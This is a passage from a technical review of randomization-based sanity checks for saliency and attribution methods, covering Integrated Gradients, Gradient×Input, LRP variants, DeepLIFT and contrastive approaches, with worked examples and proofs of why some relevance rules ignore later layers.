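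$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 with half the pixels black and 0.98 with 80% black, even though the two maps are unrelated where the digit is. This agrees with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, in which two random positive vectors had a correlation of more than 0.8 when the same half of their entries were zero.

They then left out the black pixels and repeated the cascade on 50 random digits. The absolute correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4 instead of zero. Their explanation is that the map of a randomized network is roughly the image multiplied by a random vector, and the image stays the same. When they multiplied digits by random vectors, the products correlated at 0.424 on average, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The input factor alone therefore accounts for almost exactly the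 correlation that remained, which leaves little to attribute to the early layers and the architecture in this case.

The second objection concerned the signs. Keeping them lowered the correlation to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. Zeros do not inflate a signed correlation in the same way, because they rank between the negative and positive scores. In pictures that showed positive and negative scores in separate channels, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative as the randomization went on. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, which appeared broken into pieces in the randomized maps.

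Sundararajan and Taly also found that the sum of the scores approached zero. This is weaker evidence than the signs. By completeness, the sum must follow the output of the randomized network, so any other complete method would show the same result, however poorly it divided the sum among the pixels. The new weights also had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which is small enough to shrink the signal from layer to layer and leave every logit near zero. Larger random weights could produce a large sum.

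### What the conference paper kept of the claim

Adebayo and colleagues later added a note to the workshop paper to say that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* subsumed it and addressed the concerns raised in the reply. Anyone who cites the workshop paper for the view that gradient methods in general fail is therefore citing a superseded version.

The conference paper reports both signed and absolute rank correlations, and it does not list Integrated Gradients or Gradient×Input among the methods that pass or those that fail. In the Inception v3 cascade, the signed correlation for these two methods fell to zero along with the plain gradient's, but their absolute correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible in both maps after several blocks had been randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized single layers, the input's structure also remained visible in the maps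 from these two methods, which both multiply by the input.

SSIM and the similarity between histograms of oriented gradients also stayed high for these two methods, although Adebayo and colleagues computed both on maps with their signs, so keeping the signs does not by itself make the scores fall. Both measures depend on which parts of a map are flat and which are busy, and multiplying by the image makes the map nearly flat wherever the image is dark.

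Training on shuffled labels gave similar results. The maps of both methods changed, mainly in their signs, but the digit remained clearly visible. The same happened to a lesser degree with pictures of clothes. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. They argued that the change in the sum does not remove this concern, because displayed maps are rescaled and a viewer cannot see the sum of the scores.

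### One input and two random vectors

Adebayo and colleagues isolated the input factor by removing the network. They kept an ImageNet photograph $x$ fixed, replaced the gradients with two random vectors $u$ and $v$, and measured how similar $x \odot u$ was to $x \odot v$. The input dominated the products, even as they increased the noise. They concluded that methods that multiply gradients by the input could mostly be returning the input when gradients are as noisy as they usually are.

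If the random vectors have mean zero, it is unsurprising that the rank correlation persists under more noise, because making every entry of $u$ ten times larger doesn't change the order of the pixels.

Five pixels are enough to show the effect:

| Pixel | Input $x$ | $u$ | $v$ | $x \odot u$ | $x \odot v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | 1 | −16 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
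| 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

For $n$ pixels without ties, Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. If the pixels are ranked by absolute score, with 5 for the highest, the ranks are (4, 5, 3, 2, 1) in one map and (5, 4, 2, 3, 1) in the other. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. If the pixels are ranked by signed score, the ranks are (5, 1, 4, 2, 3) and (5, 4, 1, 3, 2). The squared differences then add up to 20, so the correlation is 0.

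The absolute correlation of 0.8 comes from the input, not from the vectors, whose absolute entries correlate at about −0.4. Bright pixels tend to get large scores whatever the gradient is. Adding five black pixels to the image would raise the absolute correlation to 0.97.

How strong this effect is in a real image depends on how much its pixel values vary. The logarithm of an absolute score is $\log|x_i| + \log|u_i|$, and only the first term is common to both maps. If $V$ is the variance of $\log|x_i|$ over the nonzero pixels and the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian numbers, the two sets of logarithms have the correlation

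$$\frac{V}{V + \pi^2/8}.$$

When every nonzero pixel has the same absolute value, $V$ is zero and so is the correlation. When half of the nonzero pixels have ten times the absolute value of the other half, the correlation is about 0.52. The signed products $x_i u_i$ and $x_i v_i$ are uncorrelated for any image because the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent.

A linear model $S(x) = w \cdot x$ shows the same thing without any simulation. Its gradient is $w$, so random weights give a map of pure noise. Integrated Gradients gives $(x-\bar{x}) \odot w$, which with a black baseline and random weights is a noisy copy of the image. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, which would violate completeness, but a constant factor does not affect the argument.)

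A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues thought the similarity was only a side effect of a deeper fault. Multiplying by the input gives the value zero a special role. This makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means no stroke, but in a photograph black is no more "absent" than grey or white. The reviewer considered this the main reason to avoid such methods. For Integrated Gradients, the special value is the baseline, which the user can choose. A grey baseline would give grey pixels zero attribution and allow black pixels nonzero attribution, so the part of the map that survives randomization would change with the baseline.

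### Maps with and without the input factor

The random-vector experiment shows that the input factor could produce the similarity. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascade on Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x - \bar{x}$ to measure how much of the similarity it produces in real networks. Removing the factor leaves the average gradient along the path.

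They used an Inception network for the images and repeated the randomization ten times per layer. From the third step of the cascade, the maps without the input factor looked random, while those with it still showed the image. SSIM without the factor was almost half its value with it. Ten images showed a pattern similar to that of the first image they examined. However, Spearman's signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random, and it stayed there, so the factor made no difference by this measure.

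Kokhlikyan and colleagues also removed the input factor from DeepLIFT and from two methods related to SHAP, a family that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. All three then responded to the randomization. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, but neither multiplies by the input, so the failure of guided backpropagation must have another cause. DeepLIFT replaces the chain rule and still passed on visual inspection, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues count it among the methods that leave the gradients unmodified.

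With shuffled MNIST labels, the maps with the factor again showed the digit and those without it looked random.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the average squared gap between the change in output that a map predicts for a perturbed input and the actual change. For Integrated Gradients with the input factor, averaged over ten images, it was 2.8 in the trained network and about 12.7 million after the randomization had passed through one of the middle groups of layers. They suggest that random weights make the network's function less smooth, so that a sum over a limited number of points on the path no longer approximates the integral well. Replacing ReLUs and max-pooling with smooth substitutes reduced the infidelity considerably. Some of the change in a map during cascading randomization may therefore be numerical error, which would make the method look more sensitive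 to the weights than it is.

Errors of that size also suggest outputs or scores in the thousands. The random weights here came from Xavier initialization, which scales them to the size of each layer, and the sum of the scores evidently doesn't have to approach zero as it did for Sundararajan and Taly.

### Why text behaves differently

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. Both versions of Integrated Gradients, with and without the input factor, changed after the first randomized layer. The median cosine similarity to the original map was near zero for both, and so was the median rank correlation, though the rank correlation varied more than it did for images. They conclude that results for images do not carry over to text.

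The reason lies in how a text map gets its scores. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers, its embedding. Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list, but nobody can read scores for single embedding dimensions, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added them up to one score per token. If $e$ is the token's embedding, $\bar{e}$ the baseline and $g$ the average gradient, the token's score is

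$$\sum_d (e_d - \bar{e}_d)\, g_d .$$

In a randomized network, the terms have mixed signs and largely cancel. If the entries of $g$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert e - \bar{e}\rVert$. The input therefore affects the size of a token's score only through the distance of the token's embedding from the baseline. This distance varies much less from token to token than brightness does between a white stroke and a black background, so the input factor has hardly any pattern to preserve.

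But the results for images and text differ less than the conclusion suggests. The main measure was SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which keeps the signs, for text. The median signed rank correlations were near zero for both. The remaining difference is that an image has visible structure that can survive the loss of the signs, while a short sentence has almost none.

### A weather model, with the input as a control

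Inputs also have structure of their own in weather forecasting. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input on a graph neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead from two earlier states of the atmosphere. The network's input has about 4.8 million entries in 166 fields, each covering one variable, such as temperature at a given height, at one of the two times. The baseline is the average climate, so the input factor measures how far the weather is from that average.

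They randomized all the weights at once, using five random seeds, and made four comparisons: the trained model's map with a randomized model's map, two randomized models' maps with each other, the trained model's map with the input, and a randomized model's map with the input. The last three help interpret the first. If a method mostly returned its input, comparing its maps with the input would show this directly.

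They compared the maps using Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Each forecast depends mostly on nearby locations, so most scores are almost zero, and they expected these scores to inflate Spearman's correlation, much as the black pixels do in MNIST. They also ranked the fields by their total absolute scores and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of fields two rankings put in the same order.

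In forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's maps and field rankings resembled those of randomized models less than the randomized models' resembled each other. The maps had almost no correlation with the input, but the field rankings correlated with the magnitude of the input fields, so the input factor has a visible effect again when the comparison uses absolute values. These results held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 with especially large errors. Gradient×Input did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

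Field rankings correlate with input size, so they might merely list the largest inputs. Lucatelli and colleagues tested this by removing fields, which they did by setting each to its average, and recording how much the forecast changed. The attribution totals predicted these changes better than field size did, so a ranking can resemble the input and still be informative about the model.

The experiment did not include any modified backpropagation method, so it supports Integrated Gradients without comparing the two families. The resemblance among randomized models also likely comes from the network's direct connection, which copies the latest value of the predicted variable to the output, where a learned correction is added. This connection is unrelated to the input factor and remains when the weights are random.

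The related project *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) reports the same outcome more briefly for Aurora, a large weather model. Full randomization removed the learned structure from the maps, which the project describes as a necessary but not sufficient check.

### When absolute values are the right comparison

Absolute values are appropriate when people will use the map without its signs. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute scores, or at variables ranked by total absolute attribution, would not notice if half the signs flipped. If that heatmap looks the same for a random network, this is a problem for the user even when the signed correlation is zero. The sign of a plain gradient also often doesn't matter, because it indicates whether the pixel should become brighter or darker to raise the output, and many users only want to know where the network is sensitive.

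Even then, the result has to be compared with a nonzero reference value. For non-black MNIST pixels this value is about 0.42, which is the correlation between the two products when the same digit is multiplied by two random vectors. A method whose correlation falls to this level has changed as much as its input factor allows. Pixels equal to the baseline have to be left out because their scores cannot change.

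Other measures on maps without signs also need a reference value. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer on medical images, Integrated Gradients changed more than the other methods under full randomization, yet its maps before and after still had a cosine similarity of 0.628. These maps presumably had no signs, because one of the accompanying measures works only on maps without negative scores. Two unrelated maps of absolute Gaussian scores have a cosine of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so 0.628 need not indicate any resemblance. The map that the transformer itself produces kept a cosine of 0.963, although its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth hardly more than by chance.

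Attribution maps should not be compared by absolute value when the signs are part of the explanation. In Integrated Gradients, a pixel whose score changes sign has switched between raising and lowering the output, and an absolute comparison misses this. The same holds for LRP-0 and for DeepLIFT with a zero baseline wherever they equal Gradient×Input. However, a signed correlation near zero is only limited evidence in a method's favour, since noise in the maps can also lower the correlation.

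Reporting both versions takes little extra work. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) did so for 1,000 ImageNet images and again found guided backpropagation insensitive to the weights, along with RectGrad, a stricter variant of it. For comparing the two families, though, removing the input factor is more informative than either version. This factor leaves a copy of the image in Integrated Gradients however the weights change, and guided backpropagation has no such factor. An absolute correlation of 0.8 can therefore mean that the gradients changed almost completely in Integrated Gradients, but that guided backpropagation is really insensitive to the weights.

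## The 2020 experiments: most relevance propagation rules ignore the later layers

In the 2018 experiments, only guided backpropagation and its variant Guided GradCAM clearly failed the randomization test. In a paper for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sixt and colleagues extended the test to most other modified backpropagation methods. Of these, only DeepLIFT passed. The others' maps hardly depended on the weights of the later layers, and Sixt and colleagues also proved why this happens for the z+ rule.

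The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Unlike VGG-16, ResNet-50 ends in a single fully connected layer. It also has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The small network has four convolutional and two fully connected layers. All measurements come from 200 validation images.

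The comparison also included Excitation Backprop, which uses the z+ rule, and two methods that estimate from data which input pattern drives each unit. PatternNet sends the signal back through these patterns instead of the weights, and PatternAttribution sends it back through the patterns multiplied entry by entry with the weights.

### Random weights, random classes and random relevance

Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16 and compared the maps by SSIM. For the methods that failed, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomization passed the fully connected layers and reached the convolutional ones, while the other methods' maps changed. They found the same split on ResNet-50.

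For Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP-α1β0, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map. Random weights can make the logit negative, and the z+ rule then gives every pixel a negative score. To avoid counting this reversal as a change, Sixt and colleagues compared both the new map and its inverse with the original and reported the higher SSIM. This is reasonable because a user learns from the reversal only that the logit is now negative.

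Another of the 2020 experiments kept the trained weights and compared the map for the true class with the map for a random one. For the failing methods, the two maps again had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, LRP-α1β0 gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were rescaled to the range 0 to 1, their absolute difference (L1 norm) was 0.000371.

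Researchers call such a method class-insensitive. Gu, Yang and Tresp had already described this problem with LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They applied the z+ rule to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with a special rule for the first layer. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for a group of ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

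The problem is easy to miss because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture, so a map of that object looks right whichever class produced it. They add that the problem may not affect some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local low-level features may be enough, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scan contains no conflicting evidence.

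*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the distance between the maps for two classes. This distance was much larger for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LRP than for deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The LRP result is consistent with those of Sixt and colleagues only if the rule used was close to LRP-0. Deep Taylor Decomposition also had a larger distance than guided backpropagation, but inspection showed that its maps were class-insensitive. Differences in scale could explain this, because two maps with the same pattern are far apart if one is a large multiple of the other.

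Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence to find where in the network the information disappears. They replaced the relevance in a late layer with random Gaussian numbers, propagated it backward, and repeated this with new random numbers. They then computed the cosine between the two signals at each layer the signals passed through. If two unrelated signals point in the same direction at the first layer, the map cannot contain much information about anything above the starting layer. They used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 backward passes per method.

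The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every modified backpropagation method except DeepLIFT and LRP-0. LRP-α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. LRP-α1β0 and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge, and the median cosine for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each grid position. A value of 1 therefore means that the same features stand out in both signals at each position, although one position may receive far more relevance than another.

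### Why the z+ rule loses information

Under the z+ rule, one backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix:

$$R_{l-1} = Z_l^{+} R_l, \qquad (Z_l^{+})_{ij} = \frac{z_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{jk}^{+}} .$$

No entry of this matrix is negative. Each column adds up to 1, because the rule passes on all the relevance that a unit receives. The map for a network with $n$ layers is

$$R_0 = Z_1^{+} Z_2^{+} \cdots Z_n^{+} R_n ,$$

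where $R_n$ holds the logit of the chosen class and zeros for the other classes.

Suppose that the matrices of the first few layers multiply to a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its columns are multiples of one another. Since every column adds up to 1, the columns must then all equal the same vector $c$. Multiplying such a matrix by any relevance vector gives $c$ times the sum of that vector's entries. The z+ rule keeps this sum equal to the logit, so the map is

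$$R_0 = S(x)\, c .$$

The vector $c$ depends only on the first few layers and the input. Together, the later layers contribute only one number, the logit, and rescaling the map for display removes it.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 as the number of matrices grows. (Mathematicians had already proved a similar result for square matrices.) Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the columns of the product so far, scaled to length 1, and let $s$ be the cosine of the largest angle between any two of them. One more matrix turns these columns into sums such as $\sum_i a_i v_i$ and $\sum_j b_j v_j$, in which no coefficient is negative. The new columns therefore lie inside the cone that the old ones span, and the largest angle cannot grow:

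$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, (v_i \cdot v_j)}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i \rVert \, \lVert \sum_j b_j v_j \rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, s}{\sum_i a_i \sum_j b_j} \;=\; s .$$

The inequality holds because every pair of old columns has a cosine of at least $s$, and because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths.

The smallest cosine thus never falls, and it cannot exceed 1, so it approaches a limit. If this limit were below 1, the cosine would keep growing by a factor that stays above 1 and would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The limit is therefore 1, and all the columns converge to the same direction.

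The proof assumes that the layers have a maximum size and that the matrices themselves approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no position is nonzero in both, as happens when two units draw on completely separate inputs.

A real network has a fixed number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence with random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if its filters covered a single position. With non-negative matrices in which half the entries were zero, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

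Real convolutions converge more slowly because they mix positions only gradually. A 1×1 filter passes relevance from each position only to the same position in the layer below. The columns for different positions are orthogonal, so each position converges separately. Overlapping 3×3 filters spread the convergence step by step across the image. In ResNet-50, the last group of layers has a grid of only 7×7 positions, so a few such filters cover most of it and the convergence there is considerable.

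### Three units per layer

A small network shows the convergence in numbers. Every layer has three units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the three values below it with the weights 2, 1 and −2. The order of the weights moves along by one from unit to unit:

$$2h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3, \qquad 2h_2 + h_3 - 2h_1, \qquad 2h_3 + h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

If the input is (1, 1, 1), each sum is 1, so every unit in every layer has the value 1 and every ReLU is active.

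The z+ rule ignores the weight −2 and divides relevance in the ratio 2 to 1. With one layer, the map is (2/3, 1/3, 0) for the first output and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for the second, and the cosine between them is 0.40. The table shows how the first output's map and this cosine change as the network becomes deeper.

| Layers | z+ rule | Cosine | Gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0.40 | (2, 1, −2) | −0.44 |
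| 2 | (0.44, 0.44, 0.11) | 0.73 | (0, 8, −7) | −0.50 |
| 3 | (0.33, 0.44, 0.22) | 0.90 | (−23, 30, −6) | −0.50 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.41, 0.30) | 0.96 | (−112, 49, 64) | −0.50 |

Gradient×Input and LRP-0 give the same maps as the gradient here, because the input is all ones.

Both methods fit one formula. After $k$ layers, the cosine is

$$\frac{1 - q^{k}}{1 + 2q^{k}} ,$$

with $q = 1/3$ for the z+ rule and $q = 13$ for the gradient. The scores in every map add up to 1, so all maps share the same average. What separates the outputs is the deviation from this average, and $q$ is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of that deviation. The z+ rule shrinks the deviation in every layer and the map approaches (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for each output. In the gradient, the deviation grows, and the maps for the three outputs spread to angles of 120 degrees, the widest possible spacing for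 three directions in a plane.

### Rules that keep negative relevance

With $\beta$ above zero, the αβ rule keeps some negative relevance, so the proof no longer applies. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Sixt and colleagues found that both settings converge. LRP-α5β4 still converged considerably on ResNet-50 and less so on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

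In the three-unit network, the α2β1 rule does not converge, since its $q$ is 13/3. The difference comes from the width of the layers. For random Gaussian weights, equal activations and $n$ units in every layer, a rough calculation gives

$$q \approx \frac{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}{n} .$$

When a layer is wide, each unit in the layer below receives relevance from many units, and the differences between them average out. By this formula, α1β0 converges with more than about 2 units per layer, α2β1 with more than about 15, and α5β4 with more than about 128. Trained convolutional networks do not meet the assumptions, but the formula puts the rules in the same order as the experiments.

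DeepLIFT escapes because it lets positive and negative relevance turn into each other. It keeps the two in separate streams, $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$. For units whose value rose relative to the baseline, the positive stream in a linear layer follows

$$r^{+}_{l-1} = (W_l^{+})^{\top} r^{+}_{l} + (W_l^{-})^{\top} r^{-}_{l} ,$$

where $W^{+}$ holds the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. The negative stream works the same way with the roles exchanged, and adding the two gives $W_l^{\top}(r^{+}_l + r^{-}_l)$. The total therefore follows the weights with their signs, as the gradient does, and evidence for and against the class can still cancel. In the three-unit network with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives exactly the gradient's column of the table.

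Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange from DeepLIFT, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered method converged about as fast as LRP-α1β0. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because nothing else about the method had changed.

The evidence for the pattern methods is more mixed. To compute a pattern, PatternNet multiplies a unit's weights by the covariance matrix of its inputs, which pulls the patterns of all units toward the direction in which the inputs vary most. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest, so the matrix was already fairly close to rank 1. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues have only measurements on a single set of patterns and no proof.

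The rank-1 argument does not cover guided backpropagation, deconvolution or RectGrad, because they rectify the signal and rectification is not a matrix multiplication. In the three-unit network, the cosine between the guided maps for two outputs is −0.34 after both two and three layers. These methods fail instead because they partially copy the image, as Nie and colleagues described.

### Competing explanations

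Gu and colleagues argued that the maps have the same pattern for every class because of the ReLU masks and the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers. Only active units receive relevance, and the same units are active whichever class the method explains. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation because the gradient uses the same masks and positions but still changes with the class. The three-unit network is also evidence against it, since the z+ maps converge there even though every unit is active and there is no pooling.

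Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer an explanation based on the size of the scores. They also write LRP as a product of matrices. For the αβ rule, they show that the largest singular value of a layer with $m$ outputs is at most

$$\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{(1+\beta)^2+\beta^2} ,$$

however large the weights are. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the norms of the weights. They say that this independence explains why LRP responds so little when the weights are randomized from the output down.

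The bound limits the size of the scores but does not determine their pattern. Multiplying every weight in the three-unit network by ten makes the gradient larger but leaves its map unchanged after rescaling. The α2β1 rule satisfies the bound in that network, but its maps for different outputs still diverge. Since the randomization test usually compares rescaled maps, the convergence of directions is a more convincing explanation than the bound.

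In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) object that the rank-1 argument leaves out guided backpropagation and RectGrad, although these two methods produce maps similar to those of the z+ rule. They treat all these methods as rules that filter out negative terms, and they extend Nie and colleagues' argument about random filters to the whole group. In their theory, the signal realigns with the activations at every layer, even with new random weights, so the map changes little.

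To distinguish between the two theories, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them. They kept 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much more of their content than under randomization. The researchers take this as evidence against the rank-1 argument, which they read as implying that no change in the upper layers can affect the map.

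That reading is too strong for a convolutional network. Sixt and colleagues claim full convergence only for dense layers and slower convergence across positions, so the upper layers can still determine how much relevance each region gets. Removing almost all the weights can also produce the zero and orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. But the experiment does show that these methods respond to some changes in the upper layers, even if they are insensitive to random weights there.

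Another of their experiments supports the convergence. They started the backward pass from the most active 10% of the units in a layer, and then from the least active 10% of those with nonzero activation. The two resulting maps differed visibly for lower layers, but for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, the difference disappeared in the higher layers, even though the two sets of starting units did not overlap.

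### Composite LRP

A common repair is to use different LRP rules in different parts of the network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for example, uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and a rule for bounded inputs near the pixels. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji} + \gamma z_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_k \left(z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^{+}\right)}\, R_j .$$

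LRP-$\gamma$ equals LRP-0 when $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows. In the three-unit network, the maps converge when $\gamma$ is above 2.

Sixt and colleagues tested a composite that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones, with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, its maps changed when they randomized the weights, so the composite responds to the layers that LRP-α1β0 ignores. However, the change was mostly in brightness. Some regions became stronger and others weaker, while the structure inside each region stayed the same. This agrees with the cosine similarity measurements, in which the signals stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to converge once the αβ rule applied.

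The three-unit network behaves similarly. If the layer nearest the output uses LRP-0 and the three layers below it use the z+ rule, the cosine similarity between the maps for two outputs is 0.26, compared with 0.96 when all four layers use the z+ rule. With six z+ layers below the LRP-0 layer, the cosine similarity rises to 0.95. LRP-0 makes the signals more different at the start, but every z+ layer shrinks the difference.

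ResNet-50 benefits less because it has only one fully connected layer. The layer below it averages over the whole 7×7 grid, so every position receives the same relevance vector. The convolutions on that grid then converge across nearly the whole image. Sixt and colleagues therefore conclude that the composite does not remove the global convergence in this network.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues proposed to subtract what the maps of different classes have in common. They compute one LRP map $R$ for the chosen class and another, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for its opposite, and keep the positive part of the difference:

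$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}) .$$

To represent the opposite of "zebra", they either spread the zebra logit evenly over all other classes or reverse the sign of the output weights for "zebra". *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) formulates the first version as a single backward pass. For $N$ classes, the pass starts with relevance $S$ at the chosen class and $-S/(N-1)$ at each of the others, so the total is zero.

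In pictures of zebras and elephants together, plain LRP highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal of that class. For a photograph of a toyshop, plain LRP also produced almost the same map for eight units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, while contrastive LRP highlighted different toys, such as a lion for one unit and a gorilla for another.

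Gu and colleagues then covered a patch of 9×9 pixels around the highest score in each map and measured how far the true class's output fell, averaged over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
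| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The gain over LRP is clear on AlexNet but small on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation does best. A class-insensitive method can do well here because most of the pictures have one main object, and covering part of it lowers the output for the right class.

Sixt and colleagues argue that the subtraction does not remove the convergence. If the two maps had converged completely, both would be multiples of $c$, and after normalization their difference would be zero. Contrastive LRP displays the small remainder that has not yet converged.

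In the three-unit network with four layers, the z+ maps for the three outputs are (8, 11, 8), (8, 8, 11) and (11, 8, 8), each divided by 27. Subtracting the average of the other two maps from the first and keeping the positive part gives (0, 1/9, 0). The same steps give (0, 0, 1/9) for the second output and (1/9, 0, 0) for the third, so the contrastive maps do not overlap. But near this input the first output equals $-112x_1 + 49x_2 + 64x_3$. The third pixel raises this output most, yet its score is zero. The values left after subtraction also shrink by a factor of about 1.7 with each further layer, so in a deep network they are little more than rounding error.

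Contrastive Excitation Backprop has the same limit. It subtracts a second set of positive contributions, calculated from the reversed weights, but only in the last fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues note that its maps would become class-insensitive again if the network had more fully connected layers below that one.

### Competition among labels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, treat a pixel's score in each class's map as a vote for that class. The map for the chosen class keeps a pixel's positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels get zero. When applied to Gradient×Input, the method is called Competitive Gradient×Input (CGI).

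The votes are comparable only if each map adds up to its logit. Gradient×Input maps do this exactly in ReLU networks without biases, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In a VGG-19 with biases, Gupta and Arora plotted the sums against the logits for one random image and found a roughly linear relation.

The competition worked as intended in the randomization test. On VGG-19, randomizing any layer left the outline of a bird visible in the Gradient×Input map but made the CGI map almost blank. Applied to LRP on VGG-16, the competition removed much but not all of the bird. It also removed the digit from the map of an AlexNet that had memorized shuffled MNIST labels. On trained networks, the researchers judged CGI maps to be about as good as those of Gradient×Input.

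The blank maps follow almost directly from the rule. With random weights, no class has an advantage at any pixel, so the chosen class has the highest of the $k$ class scores with probability $1/k$ and the lowest with probability $1/k$. On ImageNet, the rule therefore keeps about two scores in a thousand. It keeps more in a trained network because the predicted class's scores add up to a larger logit, often two to four times as large as the others.

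Passing the test in this way does not prove that the remaining scores are right. Suppose that the z+ maps have converged completely, so that the map for class $k$ is $S_k c$. In the trained network, the predicted class has the highest logit, so it wins every pixel and the competition returns $c$ unchanged. Once the last layer is randomized, that class will rarely have the highest or lowest of the 1,000 logits, so it will usually lose every pixel and the map will go blank. The method would pass the test even though its map of the trained network contained nothing from the later layers except which class had the highest logit.

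## The 2023 reply: noise passes the test, and faithful maps should partly persist

A map that survives randomization counts against its method only if a correct map would have changed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (CVPR 2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that a faithful map should often partly persist, and that randomizing from the output layer down favours noisy maps.

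Most of the six authors helped write the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, and five of them devised the occlusion test that they adapted for this study. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are short calculations that anyone can repeat.

### Two tests with opposite rankings

An occlusion test leaves the network as trained and changes the image. It hides the regions with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. The further it falls, the better the map shows what the network relies on.

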